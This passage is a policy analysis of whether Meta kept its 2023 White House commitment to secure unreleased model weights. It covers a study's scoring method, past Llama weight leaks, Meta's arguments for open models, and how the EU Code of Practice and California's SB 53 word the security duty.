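Wang and colleagues scored flagship models partly because the September wording refers to each company's "most advanced model" and partly because the July wording names several flagships as examples. That is a reasonable way to choose one model per company, but they do not seem to have checked whether each flagship exceeded either threshold. This matters for Llama 3.3, because on two of the three readings the promise may not have required Meta to protect the model's weights even while they were secret.

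### The case for default points

Elsewhere in the study, companies did not lose points for promises that had nothing to apply to. On the promise to mark audio and images as AI-generated, Wang and colleagues gave eight of the 16 companies all four points by default because they did not develop models that produce either. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The researchers also gave default points on single indicators. Amazon, for example, got the point for marking audio because its Nova models had no audio capabilities. Palantir got three default points for weight security for the same reason.

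Meta could ask for the same treatment, arguing that it can't fail to keep a public flagship model secret, just as a company without an image generator can't fail to watermark its images. Three default points would raise Meta's score from 66.7%, which ties it for fifth place, to 23 of 30, or 76.7%, which would tie it with Google for third. Dropping the three indicators for Meta instead would give it 20 of 27, or 74.1%, just above Microsoft's 73.3%.

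Dropping the indicators would be the better of these two corrections, because default points give credit for security that no one has documented. Meta was one of six companies that scored zero on weight security and had a flagship model whose weights outsiders could download. The others were IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Stability AI and Cohere (for non-commercial use only). Giving all six the default points would raise the average for weight security from 22.9% to 60.4% without any new evidence. Excluding those six and Palantir would leave the other nine companies with an average of 29.6%, which is still low.

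The analogy with watermarking is also weaker than it looks. A text model never produces images, so the duty to mark them never arises, but Llama 3.3's weights were secret until Meta published them. By then the promise had bound Meta for more than 16 months, and it would be odd to decide whether it had ever applied to Meta by looking only at the final three and a half weeks.

### What Meta still had to protect

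The promise covers a company's other models as well as its flagship, and Meta was training new ones. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that training of the Llama 4 models was under way, so Meta must have had unreleased weights for its next generation at the cut-off. It published two of those models in April 2025. It also announced a third, Behemoth, with around two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), but never released it. The White House text was written for unreleased weights like these, whether or not it also applies to Llama 3.3.

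Wang and colleagues also considered products other than the flagship model when scoring other promises. Llama 3.3 produces only text, but instead of giving Meta default points for watermarking, they credited the company for AudioSeal, its technique for marking AI-generated speech, and for visible labels on AI-generated images. They likewise scored OpenAI on its image generator, although its flagship was the text model o1. By that approach, it was fair to ask what Meta had published about protecting any of its unreleased models. But their stated reason for Meta's zero on cybersecurity refers specifically to "their Llama models", a family known mainly for being public.

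Microsoft earned two points with Phi-4 as its flagship, but this is weaker evidence against Meta's excuse than it seems, because Microsoft had not yet fully opened the model by the study's cut-off. It introduced Phi-4 in mid-December 2024 on its own Azure platform, under a research licence. In January 2025, just after the cut-off, it put the weights on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website where anyone can now download them, under a much more permissive licence.

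But Microsoft's points came from the document it had prepared for the UK summit in 2023, more than a year before Phi-4 existed. The same document would presumably have earned them even if Microsoft had published Phi-4 a month earlier. A company can describe how it guards unreleased weights in general and then publish particular models whenever it likes, so Meta could have provided such a description too.

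Still, no company with a fully open flagship earned a point, while five of the nine others (again leaving out Palantir) did. Companies that give their best weights away probably have less reason to advertise how well they guard the rest, because their customers can already run the model on their own machines. If so, the scores on this promise partly measured how much a company's business depends on secrecy. But fifteen companies are too few to be confident about this, and four with closed flagships (Adobe, Apple, Inflection and Scale AI) also scored zero.

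### What happens when weights get out early

Meta had already had a model's weights leak before it signed the promise. In February 2023 it announced the first LLaMA model and offered the weights to approved researchers, case by case, for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

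Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also asked websites to take copies down, and in a notice to the code-sharing site GitHub it called the upload an unauthorised distribution of its property and a copyright infringement. Such notices can remove a particular copy, but by then people were already reporting that they were running the model on their own computers.

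The leak came more than four months before the promise, so it can't count as a breach. It is also little evidence about the security of Meta's own servers, because Meta had deliberately sent the weights to a limited group outside the company. If the same thing had happened after July 2023, Meta could have argued that it had already released the weights, and a critic could have answered that the public release was plainly unsanctioned. The White House text doesn't settle which argument is right.

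Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices after the leak. On 18 July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use, and three days later the White House announced the promise. Meta evidently saw no conflict between the two, and it was right, because the promise covers only unreleased weights.

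The evidence for a second early leak is much weaker. An AI newsletter, GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, reported that a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, almost 820 gigabytes, had appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan shortly before the official launch on 23 July 2024. The newsletter put the word "accidentally" in quotation marks, and it is not a strong enough source to establish that the file was genuine or how it got out. If the report is right, this leak did fall within the period of the promise, and the model was in scope on at least two of the three readings. The leak would have done little practical harm, since Meta was about to give the same weights to everyone, but it would matter more as evidence of how well Meta controlled unreleased weights.

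Neither episode could affect Meta's score, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaked information and media reports. A company with a documented leak and a well-written security page would have scored higher than one without either.

### Meta's case for openness

Meta argued in its comments to the NTIA that people put too much faith in secrecy. It wrote that closed models create "an illusion of security", because they can also get out through security lapses, leaks or attacks that reconstruct a model from its answers. It added that if a closed model is stolen, only its developer has the information needed to limit the harm, whereas outside researchers have already been looking for flaws in an open model. Developers of closed models have to rely on their own experts to find those flaws. Since equally capable open models were already available, Meta wanted regulators to focus on responsible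 deployment of all models rather than on whether a company had released the weights.

Zuckerberg went further in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which he published on the day of the Llama 3.1 launch. In response to the argument that American companies should close their models to keep them from China, he wrote that America's adversaries are very good at espionage and that it is relatively easy to steal models that "fit on a thumb drive". He added that most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make this harder. In his view, a world of closed models would leave the best ones in the hands of a few large companies and foreign adversaries, while startups and universities went without. (At 820 gigabytes, Llama 3.1 405B does in fact fit on a large thumb drive.)

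This is a decent argument for publishing a model that a capable state could steal anyway, but it is less persuasive about everyone else. A criminal group that can't break into Meta can still download Llama, so publication gives the weights to many people who could never have stolen them. The argument is also strange coming from a company that had promised, one year earlier, to make such theft difficult. Zuckerberg did not say whether Meta was among the "most" companies whose security fell short. If it was, he was close to conceding that Meta did not adequately protect its unreleased weights.

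The case for openness also doesn't justify guarding unreleased weights badly. Meta accepted that it might be right to give some highly advanced models to researchers first, to allow time to understand the risks, and this works only if nobody else gets the weights. Meta also told the NTIA that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", citing estimates that training the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. So Meta had kept open the option of becoming a closed developer well before it became one.

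### How later rules word the duty

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with open weights much more directly than the White House did. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security commitment requires them to protect a model against theft and unauthorised release until they make the weights publicly available for download or securely delete them. The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. This exemption fits Meta's argument that a theft adds little when equally good weights are freely available, but it is narrower because it requires the open model to be better.

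Signatories must also name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, which would remove much of the vagueness in "appropriately secure". The commitment applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. If the Code had existed in 2024, a signatory with that model would have had to protect it only until launch day.

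Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not single out the security commitment, which is arguably more lenient toward open developers than the American promise Meta had already made. Refusing the Code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk but gives far less detail than the Code about what that involves.

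California took a simpler approach in SB 53, a frontier AI law in effect since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This duty doesn't cover published weights. The law doesn't prescribe a level of security, but it requires the public account that the White House left out. Meta's 2026 framework uses very similar language in its baseline of controls against "internal and external threat actors", and the law may be why that passage exists.

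### Meta's closed models of 2026

The argument that weight security doesn't apply to Meta's flagship model stopped being valid in April 2026, when Meta replaced Llama in its chatbots with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not publish. Muse Spark 1.1 also appears to be closed. For these models, Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has valuable weights that it intends to keep private, and a theft would give outsiders weights they could not otherwise download.

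The promise's scope is still ambiguous. Muse Spark almost certainly exceeds the frontier of July 2023, but if the frontier moves as newer models are released, the promise may not require Meta to protect Muse Spark's weights. Few people would accept that as a reason to leave the weights unguarded, and Meta has not made that argument.

Meta could more plausibly argue that the promise has expired, because the 2023 commitments end once regulations cover substantially the same issues, and SB 53 now regulates the security of unreleased weights. But SB 53 is a California law, and the companies made their promises to the federal government. It also lets each developer choose its own practices, so it does not replace at least two specific requirements of the promise, an insider threat program and access based on job function.
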